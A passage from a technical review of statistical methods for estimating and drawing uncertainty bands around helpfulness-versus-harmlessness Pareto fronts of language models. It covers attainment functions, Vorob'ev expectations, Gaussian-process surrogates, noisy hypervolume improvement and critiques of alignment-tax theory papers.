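The two-of-three surface is the median front, and many people would use it as the middle. Another choice is the Vorob'ev expectation, an average for random sets in which hypervolume determines which attainment surface counts as the middle.

With the reference point at (0.5, 0.5), the three runs have hypervolumes of 0.1200, 0.1244 and 0.1032, which average 0.1159. The attainment surfaces have these hypervolumes:

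| Surface | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| At least one run | 0.1378 |
| At least two runs | 0.1170 |
| All three runs | 0.0928 |

These also average 0.1159, because each small patch of area counts once for every run that covers it.

Demanding more runs makes the surface smaller. The Vorob'ev expectation is the surface at the highest level whose hypervolume is still at least the average. Here the two-of-three surface qualifies, with 0.1170, and the all-three surface is too small. In symbols, the level β* satisfies

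hypervolume at β ≤ average hypervolume ≤ hypervolume at β*, for every β above β*

The moocore documentation page *Vorob'ev threshold, expectation and deviation* calls β* the Vorob'ev threshold and treats a large difference from 0.5 as a sign that the distribution of fronts is skewed. With three runs, the threshold can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a value of 2/3 is not evidence of skew.

The same page also describes the chosen surface as the one whose hypervolume is closest to the average. That usually agrees with the inequality when there are many runs, but with three it may not. If we move the reference point to (0.70, 0.60), the average becomes 0.0275 and the two-of-three surface has a hypervolume of 0.0270. This is now slightly below the average, so the inequality selects the at-least-one surface at 0.0378, although the two-of-three surface is much closer. Anyone who uses this average with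 only a few runs should check which surface they got.

The Vorob'ev deviation measures how much the runs vary around this average. For each run, we take the area under either the run's front or the average front, but not both. This symmetric difference is 0.0054 for run 1, 0.0186 for run 2 and 0.0210 for run 3. The deviation is their mean, 0.0150, which is about 13% of the average hypervolume.

A standard deviation of the hypervolumes would miss some of this variation. Runs 1 and 2 differ in hypervolume by only 0.0044, but the symmetric difference between them is 0.0240 because run 2 gains area in some places and loses it in others.

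According to *Quantifying uncertainties on excursion sets under a Gaussian random field prior* (2015), the Vorob'ev expectation has the smallest expected symmetric difference of all sets with the same hypervolume, provided that its hypervolume exactly equals the average hypervolume. In the example the two don't quite match, but this doesn't matter because the chosen surface is also the median, which has the smallest expected symmetric difference of any set. The mismatch shrinks as the number of runs grows. *Level sets estimation and Vorob'ev expectation of random compact sets* (2010) proves that estimates of this kind are consistent, even when computed only on a grid of points.

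### Measuring fronts along rays

Tu and colleagues average fronts differently. They draw rays from the reference point up and to the right, and measure how far each front extends along each ray. This turns each front into a list of lengths, so statistics such as means and quantiles can be computed for each ray across the fronts.

A ray has a direction (a, b) with both parts positive and a² + b² = 1. For a model with helpfulness h and harmlessness s, and a reference point (r₁, r₂), the length along the ray is:

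length = the smaller of (h − r₁)/a and (s − r₂)/b

If either part is negative, the length is zero. The front's length is the largest length among its models. This is how far we can move along the ray before no model in the run meets both scores at that point.

The direction (0.8, 0.6), for example, gains four points of helpfulness for every three of harmlessness. Run 1's more helpful checkpoint is above the reference point (0.5, 0.5) by 0.38 in helpfulness and 0.22 in harmlessness. Dividing these by 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.475 and 0.367, and the checkpoint's length is the smaller, 0.367. The safer checkpoint's length is 0.325, so the run's length is the larger of the two, 0.367. The lengths for runs 2 and 3 are 0.438 and 0.350.

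The median length is 0.367, which puts the median front at (0.793, 0.720) on this ray. That point must lie on the two-of-three surface, because both methods find the targets that half of the runs attain. The mean length is 0.385, which puts the mean front further out, at (0.808, 0.731), because run 2 did so well in this direction.

Unlike the Vorob'ev expectation, which always follows one level of the attainment function, the mean front can change level from ray to ray. Only one run attains its point on this ray, but two runs attain its point on the diagonal ray, (0.773, 0.773), so a reader can't attach a single probability to the whole front. Its hypervolume is 0.1150, slightly below the runs' average of 0.1159. It can never be above that average, because area grows with the square of length and the square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares.

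The two averages may differ little in practice. Tu and colleagues compared them on a two-objective example and saw no meaningful difference. Their average takes less computation because it does not require the hypervolumes of several surfaces, but it depends on the reference point, where all the rays start. Moving that point does not change the quantile fronts, although it may change which one the Vorob'ev method selects.

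Tu and colleagues prove that when the means or quantiles from separate rays are joined into a curve, no point on it beats another on both scores. A run that reaches a certain point on one ray also attains every easier target, including some point on each of the other rays. Its length on another ray is therefore at least a fixed fraction of its length on this one, and the fraction depends only on the two directions. Since this bound holds for every run, it also holds for the means and quantiles, and it is exactly the condition that stops one point on the curve from beating another on both scores.

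The proof doesn't extend to the common "mean plus or minus one standard deviation" band. In the three-run example, the lower edge of that band rises from (0.667, 0.803) to (0.685, 0.805), so one part of the edge dominates another, which can't happen on a Pareto front. Quantile fronts are a better choice for the edges of a band.

A caption that says only "5% front" could mean either a cautious surface or a very optimistic one. Tu and colleagues' 5% quantile front is cautious, because 95% of runs reach or exceed it at each point. It therefore corresponds to the 95% level of the attainment function.

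### Targets one at a time or the whole front at once

Two of the three runs attain each corner of the two-of-three surface, but no run has a front at least as good as the whole surface. Run 1 misses (0.78, 0.78), run 2 misses (0.88, 0.66) and run 3 misses (0.72, 0.86).

Like the pointwise intervals described earlier, the attainment function covers only one pair of targets at a time. It directly gives a company's chance of getting one model with particular scores. But a company that wants both a very helpful model and a very safe one from the same run needs the probability that the run meets both pairs of targets.

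Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005), in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function*, define this joint probability and a covariance based on it:

covariance = probability of meeting both pairs − product of their separate probabilities

The corners (0.88, 0.66) and (0.72, 0.86) each have a probability of 2/3, but only run 1 meets both, so the covariance is 1/3 − 4/9, or −0.11. A negative covariance means that runs that meet one corner's targets are less likely to meet the other's. Fonseca and colleagues found this in one of their genetic algorithms, where some pairs of distant corners had a covariance below −0.21, close to the lowest possible value of −0.25. Training runs that mainly move along the front, as some of Chang and colleagues' runs seemed to, would produce the same pattern.

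A simultaneous band covers the whole front at once with the stated probability. How much the two kinds of band differ depends on how closely different parts of the front move together. Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, give a worked case from a related problem. They wanted to find all the settings of a system that are safe, with an application to storing nuclear material, and they had only a few measurements. In a one-dimensional example, they simulated 100 possible versions of the set they were estimating and checked how often each estimate lay entirely inside it:

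| Estimated set | Level required at each point | Lies wholly inside the simulated set |
|---|---|---|
| Vorob'ev expectation | 39% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 7% |
| Pointwise 95% set | 95% | 87% |
| Conservative estimate | 98.7% | 95% |

The conservative estimate is the largest set in the family that has a 95% probability of lying entirely inside the unknown set. Reaching that probability required raising the pointwise level from 95% to 98.7%, which made the set somewhat smaller.

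A developer could do the same with a front by raising the attainment level until 95% of runs attain the entire surface. The result would support a promise such as "a new run will offer trade-offs at least as good as all of these". The Vorob'ev expectation wouldn't support that promise, because it is meant to be close to a typical front, and a typical front falls short of it somewhere. The developer would have to estimate the required level from its own runs, since the 98.7% applies only to that example.

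### The next run or the average run

A band can show either where the next run's front is likely to be or how precisely the existing runs locate the average or median front. Plots often don't indicate which is shown.

*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) shades the area between two attainment surfaces, such as those that 25% and 75% of runs attain. This band shows variation between runs. More runs make its edges smoother and more reliable but don't shrink it to a line, because results will still differ between seeds.

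A confidence band around the average front does shrink as runs are added. Suppose the lengths along the ray in direction (0.8, 0.6) are normally distributed. Their standard deviation is 0.046, so the standard error of their mean is 0.046/√3, or 0.027. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval for the mean length is 0.269 to 0.500, or from (0.72, 0.66) to (0.90, 0.80) on the plot. This is wider than the range of the three observed lengths, 0.350 to 0.438.

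The attainment function can also describe uncertainty about a fixed front. Pandita, Bilionis and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget*, studied steel wire drawing, where every production run differs slightly. They defined the front by each design's average results over that variation, which makes it a fixed curve. Their attainment function gives the probability, based on the measurements so far, that this curve reaches a target. They calculated it from fronts simulated with a Gaussian process, a statistical model. The plot looks much like Watanabe's, but the band shrinks towards the curve as the data become more informative.

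The variation between runs matters most to someone about to do one more training run, while the confidence band is more relevant to someone deciding whether one recipe is better than another on average.

The simplest way to make the confidence band simultaneous is the Bonferroni correction, which splits the allowed error between the rays. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) describes it for lists of forecast scores. With many runs and a 95% band, the multiplier rises from 1.96 for one ray to 2.58 for five rays and 3.02 for twenty. The band is easy to plot, but it is too wide when the estimates for neighbouring rays move together, as they normally do.

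Resampling takes that dependence into account:

1. Draw runs at random from the existing ones, with replacement, and calculate a new mean front.
2. Record its largest distance from the original mean front along any ray.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded distances as the band's half-width.

*Confidence Regions for Means of Random Sets using Oriented Distance Functions* (2009) uses resampled maxima in a similar way to draw regions around the average of random shapes. The method needs a reasonable number of runs, though, and three runs allow only ten different resamples, ignoring order. Tu and colleagues suggest a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the runs random weights and produces a smoother set of results. But a weighted mean of three lengths always lies within their range. On the example ray, the Bayesian bootstrap gives a standard deviation of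 0.019, compared with the ordinary standard error of 0.027, and it has no equivalent of the 4.30 multiplier to compensate.

Errors in the scores also affect all these bands. Independent evaluation errors make the spread between runs look too large, by about a fifth in the earlier example (0.036 instead of 0.03). Errors that every run shares make the bands too narrow, because a lenient judge or an unusually easy set of prompts moves all the fronts outwards together, and no band based on differences between the fronts will show that shift. The winner's curse also pushes every front outwards, unless the developer scores each run's chosen checkpoints on new prompts before calculating the attainment function.

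### What three, five or twenty runs can support

Another run could fall short of the surface that all three runs attain. When three runs out of three attain a target, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate still extends down to 29%. For the target (0.75, 0.80), where the estimate is 2/3, the interval runs from 9% to 99%.

The median front does slightly better. Penn State's *For A Median*, a lesson in an online statistics course, considers the interval from the lowest to the highest of five independent observations. This interval misses the true median only if all five fall on the same side of it, which has probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. So with five runs, the range of lengths on any one ray is a 94% confidence interval for the median front there, for any continuous distribution of lengths. With three runs, it is a 75% interval.

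*The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) develops a conformal method for random curves, which a developer can use to predict an entire new front without assuming a particular distribution. The developer computes a central curve from some of the runs. For each remaining run, called a calibration run, the developer records its largest gap from the central curve. The band extends a fixed distance either side of the central curve, equal to one of the largest recorded gaps. Because each recorded gap is the largest along its curve, the band covers whole curves and not just single points.

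In the example, we can use run 1 as the centre. Along the rays, run 2's largest gap from it is 0.096 and run 3's is 0.116. A band extending 0.116 in both directions covers the entire front of a fourth run with a probability of 2/3, because the new run's gap is equally likely to rank first, second or third among the three gaps. On the example ray, this band stretches from (0.70, 0.65) to (0.89, 0.79). That is already very wide, and these runs can't give a level above 2/3. A useful 95% band needs at least 19 calibration runs, plus one for the centre. With fewer, the 95% band includes every possible curve.

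The next table compares the three budgets. The intervals for the mean assume normally distributed lengths with a standard deviation of 0.046, as on the example ray.

| | 3 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between attainment levels | 33 points | 20 points | 5 points |
| Lowest plausible success rate for a target that every run met | 29% | 48% | 83% |
| Chance that the range of lengths contains the median, one ray | 75% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
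| 95% interval for the mean length, one ray | ±0.115 | ±0.058 | ±0.022 |
| 95% intervals for five rays together | ±0.266 | ±0.096 | ±0.030 |
| Highest level for a conformal band around a whole new front | 67% | 80% | 95% |

With three runs, it is best to draw all three fronts without shading. With five, the area between the best and worst surfaces can be shaded, as long as the caption calls it the range of five runs and not a 95% band. Twenty runs are barely enough for a 95% statement about the whole front. Even then, if ten of the twenty runs met a target, the true probability of meeting it could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

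Twenty full runs are impractical for most large models, since pretraining twenty 7B models would take about 300,000 GPU-hours by Chang and colleagues' estimate. Repeating a short fine-tuning stage twenty times is much more realistic, but it leaves out the variation from pretraining.

### What the software computes

The R version of moocore calculates exact attainment surfaces for two or three objectives. According to *Exact computation of the Empirical Attainment Function (EAF)*, the user supplies the scores and a label for each run, and can request percentiles such as the best, median and worst surfaces. Other functions return the Vorob'ev threshold, the corresponding surface, the average hypervolume and the Vorob'ev deviation. The Python version has equivalents, listed under *Empirical Attainment Function (EAF)*, and can also calculate differences between two methods' attainment functions.

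Watanabe's Python package draws the surfaces and shaded bands for two objectives. It is also available through OptunaHub, a collection of add-ons for the optimisation tool Optuna. Tu and colleagues have published the code for their ray-based averages and quantiles.

Both moocore and Watanabe's package assume by default that lower scores are better. Higher scores are better for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the user has to switch both objectives to maximisation, or reverse the signs of all the scores and of the reference point. Otherwise, the result is a plausible-looking staircase through the worst models.

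Watanabe's example code, which uses 50 runs, can also mislabel surfaces when reused with only a few runs. It chooses the surfaces labelled 25%, 50% and 75% by taking those fractions of the number of runs and rounding down. With five runs, it gives the surfaces that one, two and three runs attain, which should be labelled 20%, 40% and 60%. With three runs, the lowest level rounds down to zero, which isn't a valid level.

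None of these attainment and Vorob'ev functions returns a simultaneous band, so the developer has to add the resampling or conformal step. This takes a few lines of code once the lengths along the rays are available.

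## What can be inferred about models that were never trained?

Repeating one recipe shows how much its front varies, but developers also want to know about recipes they haven't tried. Say a developer has fine-tuned one model with 10% safety examples in its data and another with 30%. The first scores (0.88, 0.76) and the second (0.76, 0.88), so neither reaches 0.80 on both. Would a model with 20% safety examples reach 0.80 on both?

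Estimating an untrained model's score from the two measured scores requires an assumption about how scores change between settings. A Gaussian process is a common way to state that assumption. Engineers, who also call it kriging, use it when each experiment is expensive, as in simulated car crashes, and training runs are expensive too.

### Scores as curves over training settings

A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve of scores as a random draw from a family of curves, in which the scores at any list of settings have a joint normal distribution. The developer chooses a prior mean m, which is the expected score before seeing any data, and a covariance function k, which describes how closely the scores at two settings move together. After some models have been trained, the prediction for a new setting x is:

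posterior mean = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ (y − m)

posterior variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the vector of measured scores, K contains the prior covariances between the trained settings, and k(x) contains the covariances between the new setting and each trained one. N is a diagonal matrix of the measured scores' error variances. If N is zero, every possible curve passes exactly through the measurements.

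For the example, we can assume a prior mean of 0.80, a prior standard deviation of 0.10, and a correlation of 0.8 between the scores at 10% and 30%. Under the simple exponential covariance, the correlation over half that distance is √0.8, or 0.894. Without measurement error, each trained model gets a weight of 0.894/1.8, or 0.497. The predicted harmlessness at 20% is then 0.80 + 0.497 × (−0.04 + 0.08), or 0.82. The posterior variance is 0.01 × (1 − 2 × 0.894 × 0.497), which gives a standard deviation of 0.033. The results for helpfulness are the same because the example is symmetrical.

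The variance formula doesn't include the measured scores, so a surprising result moves the predicted curve but doesn't widen the interval around it unless the developer also re-estimates the covariance.

That standard deviation depends heavily on how smooth the curves are assumed to be. Another common covariance, confusingly called the Gaussian covariance, allows only very smooth curves. The table shows the standard deviation of the prediction at 20% under both covariances. The last two columns use an error of 0.036 in each score, the figure given earlier for estimating a recipe's average from one run on 400 prompts.

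| Correlation between the trained models | Rough curves, no error | Smooth curves, no error | Rough curves, error of 0.036 | Smooth curves, error of 0.036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.024 | 0.062 | 0.036 |

With a correlation of 0.8 and no error, the probability that the 20% setting reaches 0.80 on both scores is 0.53 if the curves are rough and 0.99 if they are smooth. With the error included, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.59. We can't tell from the two trained models' scores which assumption is right, because both assumptions give those scores exactly the same joint distribution.

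These probabilities also assume that the two scores are independent. If their uncertainties had a correlation of −0.5, as they might when a change mostly makes a model refuse more often, the probability of 0.53 would fall to 0.47.

### From possible curves to possible fronts

Binois, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2015), in *Quantifying uncertainty on Pareto fronts with Gaussian Process conditional simulations*, turned these curves into an estimate of the whole front. Their procedure has four steps:

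1. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each score.
2. Pick a large number of settings, and draw one possible helpfulness surface and one possible harmlessness surface across all of them. (With several settings to vary, the curves become surfaces.)
3. Find the Pareto front of that draw.
4. Repeat the draws, then summarise the fronts with an attainment function and a Vorob'ev expectation, just as for repeated runs.

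Each surface has to be a single joint draw of the scores at all settings. If we drew the scores at 100 neighbouring settings independently, the best of them would be about 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, and every front would look far too good. Joint draws avoid this because the scores at neighbouring settings rise and fall together.

The simulated fronts usually lie further out than the front of the posterior means, because each draw can have its best trade-offs at different settings. The front of the means is quicker to compute but leaves out the remaining uncertainty.

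Binois's (2015) thesis, *Uncertainty quantification on pareto fronts and high-dimensional strategies in bayesian optimization*, includes the article and reports the test results. On one test problem with two settings and two objectives, 10 observations gave a wide uncertainty band and an estimated front that was clearly too optimistic about one objective. Binois attributes this to poor estimates of the trend and of how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Ten more observations greatly reduced the uncertainty.

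Binois suggests stopping the search once the Vorob'ev deviation stays below about 1% of the plotted area. On one test problem this rule would have stopped the search after 20 observations, and on another it would have continued past 30. Binois warns that the rule fails if the estimated covariance is wrong, because the deviation only measures how much the simulated fronts differ from each other and can be small even when they are all wrong.

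The fronts also cover only the settings that the developer varied. They can show what training on 20% safety data might achieve, but not what a new algorithm might, so they are far from a full estimate of the attainable front that interests regulators.

### Noise and uneven effects

Binois and colleagues assume that every observation is exact. That is reasonable for a deterministic crash simulation, which gives the same answer each time, but for language models it builds in the winner's curse. The simulated surfaces pass exactly through the measured scores, so a lucky score is treated as the true score, and no simulated front that includes the trained settings can be worse than the measured one. In the earlier example of ten identical models, the true hypervolume was 0.090, but the simulated fronts would average at least the measured 0.109, no matter how many the developer drew.

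Including the error variances in N means the surfaces don't have to pass exactly through the measurements. *GPareto* (Binois and Picheny, 2019) describes a free software package that does this. The user has to supply the error variance, as a constant or as a function of the settings. Like moocore, the package treats lower scores as better.

*Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (Barracosa, Bect and colleagues, 2022) adapts a search method called Pareto Active Learning to noisy simulators. The original method treated every tested setting as exactly known and never tested it again. The adapted version keeps some uncertainty at tested settings and can test them again. It was better than four alternatives at identifying the optimal settings on all nine test problems, and best at locating the front on seven.

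However, it had 50,000 evaluations for a grid of 441 settings and made 200 at a time. Grading 200 more answers from a trained model takes little work, but it doesn't reduce the noise from differences between training runs.

The method also assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which isn't true of pass rates. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.025 at a true pass rate of 0.50 and 0.011 at 0.95.

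Barracosa and colleagues add that one can know the front well without knowing which settings produce it, and vice versa. A developer might be confident that some data mix reaches (0.80, 0.80) without knowing whether that mix contains 18% or 24% safety examples.

The usual covariance functions make a further assumption, called stationarity: the correlation between two settings depends only on the distance between them. Under this assumption, going from 0% to 5% safety data should change a score about as much as going from 45% to 50%. The first few safety examples probably matter much more than that. A single covariance then has to compromise, giving intervals that are too narrow where scores change quickly and too wide where they barely change. Putting the setting on a logarithmic scale may help, but it means guessing the shape in advance. (Scores that change with time raise a separate problem,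 which comes up later.)

### Choosing the next model to train

A developer can also use a Gaussian process to choose which model to train next. Expected hypervolume improvement is the average amount by which a new model would increase the hypervolume of the current front. With a reference point of (0.5, 0.5), the models with 10% and 30% safety data have a hypervolume of 0.130. Training a model with 20% safety data would add 0.004 on average, assuming rough curves with a correlation of 0.8 and no error. The developer would calculate the expected improvement for every candidate setting and train a model at the setting with the highest value.

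With noisy scores, nobody knows the current front. Imagine that a trained model measured (0.82, 0.82), but that its true scores are equally likely to be (0.78, 0.78), (0.80, 0.80) or (0.82, 0.82). An untrained candidate would score exactly (0.81, 0.81). The candidate's value depends on how the calculation treats the trained model:

| Current front used | Hypervolume the candidate adds |
|---|---|
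| The measured scores | 0 |
| The average of the possible scores | 0.0061 |
| Each possible front, then averaged | 0.0079 |

The last row is noisy expected hypervolume improvement, which Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, introduced. In full, it draws possible true scores for the trained models and the candidate together, then averages the improvement:

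value of x = average over draws of [hypervolume of (front in the draw + x's scores in the draw) − hypervolume of the front in the draw]

The last row is higher than the middle one because a bad candidate leaves the hypervolume unchanged instead of reducing it, so the possibility that the current front is worse than it looks counts in full. If the Gaussian process is right, the method makes the best choice for a developer who can run only one more experiment and wants the largest expected hypervolume. It doesn't plan several experiments ahead.

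Daulton and colleagues first tested averaging over the possible fronts on BraninCurrin, an artificial problem with two settings and two objectives, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each objective's range. Ordinary expected hypervolume improvement concentrated on observations that looked good because of noise, and most of its points formed clumps. Replacing the measurements with the model's posterior means also produced clumps. Averaging over the possible fronts spread the points along the whole front.

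They repeated most of their comparisons 100 times. The new method and a faster approximation of it performed best on the noisy problems, and the new method stayed best when they raised the noise as high as 30% of the range. But the version with posterior means was often close behind, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from smoothing the scores.

Noise of 5% is realistic, though slightly low. The helpfulness scores of models A to E span 0.30, so an evaluation error of 0.02 is about 7% of their range. Adding run-to-run variance raises the error to about 12%.

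The tests are easier than a developer's situation in two ways. In all but one of the problems, the algorithms were given the exact noise variance. Daulton and colleagues also judged each search by the true scores of the points it had tested, whereas a developer has only noisy scores and must distinguish an excellent model from one that scored well by luck.

A developer can instead choose experiments for what they would reveal about the front. The method in *Multiobjective optimization using Gaussian process emulators via stepwise uncertainty reduction* (Picheny, 2013) picks the setting whose evaluation is expected to most shrink the set of settings that might still improve on the current front. This suits a developer who wants to rule out better trade-offs, because an experiment can help do that even if the resulting model is poor.

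### When the deployment condition is uncertain

The front can also depend on something the developer doesn't control, such as the language users write in or the kinds of harmful requests they send. Trappler, Helbert and Le Riche (2025), in *Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties using Conditional Pareto Fronts*, work out a separate front for each possible condition, then calculate how likely each option is to be on the front when the condition is random.

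For example, C is safer than B whenever copyright prompts make up more than a third of the harmful prompts. If that share is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 50%, there is a 58% chance that B dominates C.

Averaging over the conditions first would hide this. At the average share of 30%, B scores 0.780 on harmlessness and C scores 0.776, so B dominates C and a developer would drop C.

A high probability of being on the front does not by itself make a model worth choosing, since a model that refuses everything is on the front under every condition. The probability also does not reflect how far an option is from the front, so one that is barely dominated counts the same as one that is far behind.

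Trappler and colleagues use a Gaussian process over the settings and conditions together, and extend expected hypervolume improvement in two ways. One version picks the setting and condition that should most improve that condition's front. The other picks the setting with the highest average expected improvement over all conditions, then draws a condition at random. They tested the approach on artificial problems and the design of a cabin.

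Both versions choose one combination at a time, which makes sense if every combination needs its own simulation. With language models, though, training is the expensive part. Once a model exists, the developer can test it under twenty conditions for little extra, so testing it under only one would be wasteful.

Training more models reduces the Gaussian process's uncertainty about each condition's front, but not the uncertainty about which condition users will create.

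### Fits with only five to ten models

Binois and Picheny give a common rule of thumb, which is to start with ten observations for each setting that varies. By that rule, ten trained models are enough to study one setting, such as the share of safety data. Varying the learning rate and the length of training as well would take thirty. The overoptimistic front in Binois's test came from 10 observations with two settings, half the recommended number.

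The main difficulty is estimating the covariance. Suppose the models are equally spaced, their scores are exact, the curves are rough, and the true correlation between neighbours is 0.8. Data from five models would typically favour 0.8 over 0.5 by odds of only about 2 to 1 for each score, and data from ten models by about 4.5 to 1. Halfway between neighbours, the standard deviation is 0.033 if the correlation is 0.8 and 0.058 if it is 0.5. A developer with five models could therefore estimate 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.5, and report an interval little more than half as wide as it should be. Noisy scores make the correlation even harder to estimate.

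Most software estimates one best covariance and then treats it as known. It would be safer to average the fronts over all plausible covariances, or at least to show how the band changes between a short and a long correlation range.

Predictions outside the range of trained settings are worse. For the two models with 10% and 30% safety data, the same rough-curve model predicts a harmlessness of 0.864 at 50% safety data and 0.851 at 70%, both lower than the 0.88 measured at 30%. The predictions fall because they drift back towards the prior mean of 0.80 as the nearest trained model gets further away, not because of any evidence that more safety data makes a model less safe. Adding a trend can prevent this, but a few trained models may not be enough to estimate the trend, and a bad trend was part of the problem in Binois's test. It is better to use some of the training runs at the ends of the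 range.

Checkpoints from one training run can describe that run well, but together they provide only one observation of the run effect, so using them as extra data doesn't solve the shortage. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a Qwen model and draws fronts through six checkpoints from each training run. The checkpoints form orderly patterns, which the paper interprets as a sign of a stable response rather than noise. But successive checkpoints share a seed and most of their training, so they would form an orderly path even if another seed produced a different one. A Gaussian process that treats their errors as independent will be too confident.

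A simple check is to leave out each trained model in turn and see whether its scores fall within the intervals predicted from the others. A failure is informative, but with only five models, passing is only weak evidence that the intervals are reliable. If intervals meant to contain the scores 95% of the time did so only 70% of the time, and the checks were independent, all five models would still pass 17% of the time. With ten models, the figure would be 3%.

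Binois acknowledges that simulated surfaces may be unsuitable at the very start of a search, when the model could have large errors. The thesis offers a statistical method that needs no surfaces, but its motivating example uses samples of 50 random settings, so the method doesn't help with only five settings.

### An ellipse from theory

If theory could supply the shape of the front, a few models might be enough to locate it. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives such a shape from the geometry of a model's internal activity. The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers make it safer.

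At a given layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety increases along one direction in this space and capability along another, with an angle α between them. Training shifts the point by at most a distance B. The safety gain is the part of the shift along the safety direction, and the capability change is the part along the capability direction.

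Movement at right angles to both directions uses up the budget for nothing, so the problem reduces to a flat plane. The largest safety gain for a given capability change is then:

safety gain = capability change × cos α + sin α × √(B² − capability change²)

This curve is part of an ellipse, and the formula is correct under the assumptions. Only the falling part of the curve belongs to a Pareto front. With the capability change given first, that part runs from (B cos α, B) to (B, B cos α). At smaller capability changes the curve rises, so a different shift would improve both scores.

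With a budget of 1, different angles give these results:

| Angle | Efficient part of the curve | Largest equal gain on both | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 1) only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | (0, 1) to (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 120° | (−0.5, 1) to (1, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 180° | (−1, 1) to (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 |

When the angle α between the safety and capability directions is 60°, making the model as safe as possible also raises its capability by 0.5, while at 120° it lowers capability by 0.5. Young defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability directions, which equals cos² α when there is only one capability. Squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases.

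The tax rate correctly gives the largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged, which is √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, at both angles. It can't show whether a larger safety gain would help or hurt capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax more informatively, as the score before safety training minus the score after it. By that definition, the tax for maximum safety is −0.5 at 60° and +0.5 at 120°.

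When α is zero, the safety gain in the formula equals the capability change, so a single shift improves both as far as the budget allows, and the front shrinks to one point. Young instead describes an angle of zero as a linear, unavoidable trade-off in which any safety gain reduces capability by nearly as much. The formula puts that trade-off at 180°, where each unit of safety gained reduces capability by one unit.

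Two of Young's other results agree with this correction. First, improving capability can also improve safety when the two directions point broadly the same way. Second, the largest equal gain on two safety aims is the cosine of half the angle between them, which is highest when that angle is zero.

The mistake seems to come from confusing two kinds of angle. The angle between two directions runs from 0° to 180°, but the angle between two lines, or between larger subspaces, runs only from 0° to 90°, because a line has no forward or backward. Two directions 60° apart and two directions 120° apart both lie along lines that cross at 60°. The tax rate depends only on the lines, so it can't show whether the directions conflict.

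This also affects the paper's practical advice. Young suggests measuring the tax rate in models of increasing size and treating a capability as having a fundamental trade-off with safety if its tax rate stops falling. But a lasting overlap between the capability and safety could just as well be a benefit. For example, skill at following complicated instructions might help a model apply safety rules. Persuasive writing, Young's own example of an entangled skill, could be a real conflict, since much of the same skill can be used for manipulation. The sign of the overlap would distinguish the two cases.

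The angle is also uncertain because developers have to estimate both directions from data, and noise in those estimates makes safety and capability look more independent than they are. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and the two errors are unrelated, a true angle of 60° will appear as about 71°, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.32. The estimated tax rate is then 0.10 instead of 0.25.

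Young reports no experiments, and accepts that the earlier findings the paper discusses would fit many other theories equally well. The analysis covers only small changes to a model, and its axes measure shifts in internal activity, not shares of prompts. Converting shifts into shares depends on knowing how each score responds to a shift, which again requires trained models. An ellipse could be a sensible starting guess for a Gaussian process, but it adds no information about the angle. It always bulges outwards, so it can't represent a front with a dent like the earlier one around G.

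### A limit computed from the original model

Another theoretical front can be estimated before any training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) calculates the highest average reward that any training could reach for a given drift from the original model. It measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the trained and original models' probabilities for each answer.

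The best possible model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ allows more drift from the original model. The developer can therefore sample answers from the original model, score them, and reweight them to estimate what optimal training would achieve.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt safely 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With λ = 1, the best model answers safely 0.8e/(0.8e + 0.2) of the time, or 91.6%, at a KL divergence of 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the figures are 96.7% and 0.12. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the whole front.

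Unlike Young, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their front with real methods, on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N, which generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to their front. Models trained with the common algorithms PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it. So for a fixed reward and original model, the front through the trained models can lie well inside what is possible, and a Gaussian process fitted only to those models would be unlikely to reveal the gap.

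The estimate can only reweight answers that appear in the sample. If the original model gives a safe answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples will contain none, in which case the estimated gain will be zero.

Another limitation is that the horizontal axis measures KL divergence rather than capability. Researchers limit this drift partly to protect a model's other abilities, but two models with the same KL divergence can differ in helpfulness, and training can change a model a lot while making it more helpful. To place this limit on a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, a developer would need a reward for each score and would repeat the calculation with different weights on the two. Any errors in the reward models would still affect the result.

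## How many evaluations show which models are on the Pareto front?

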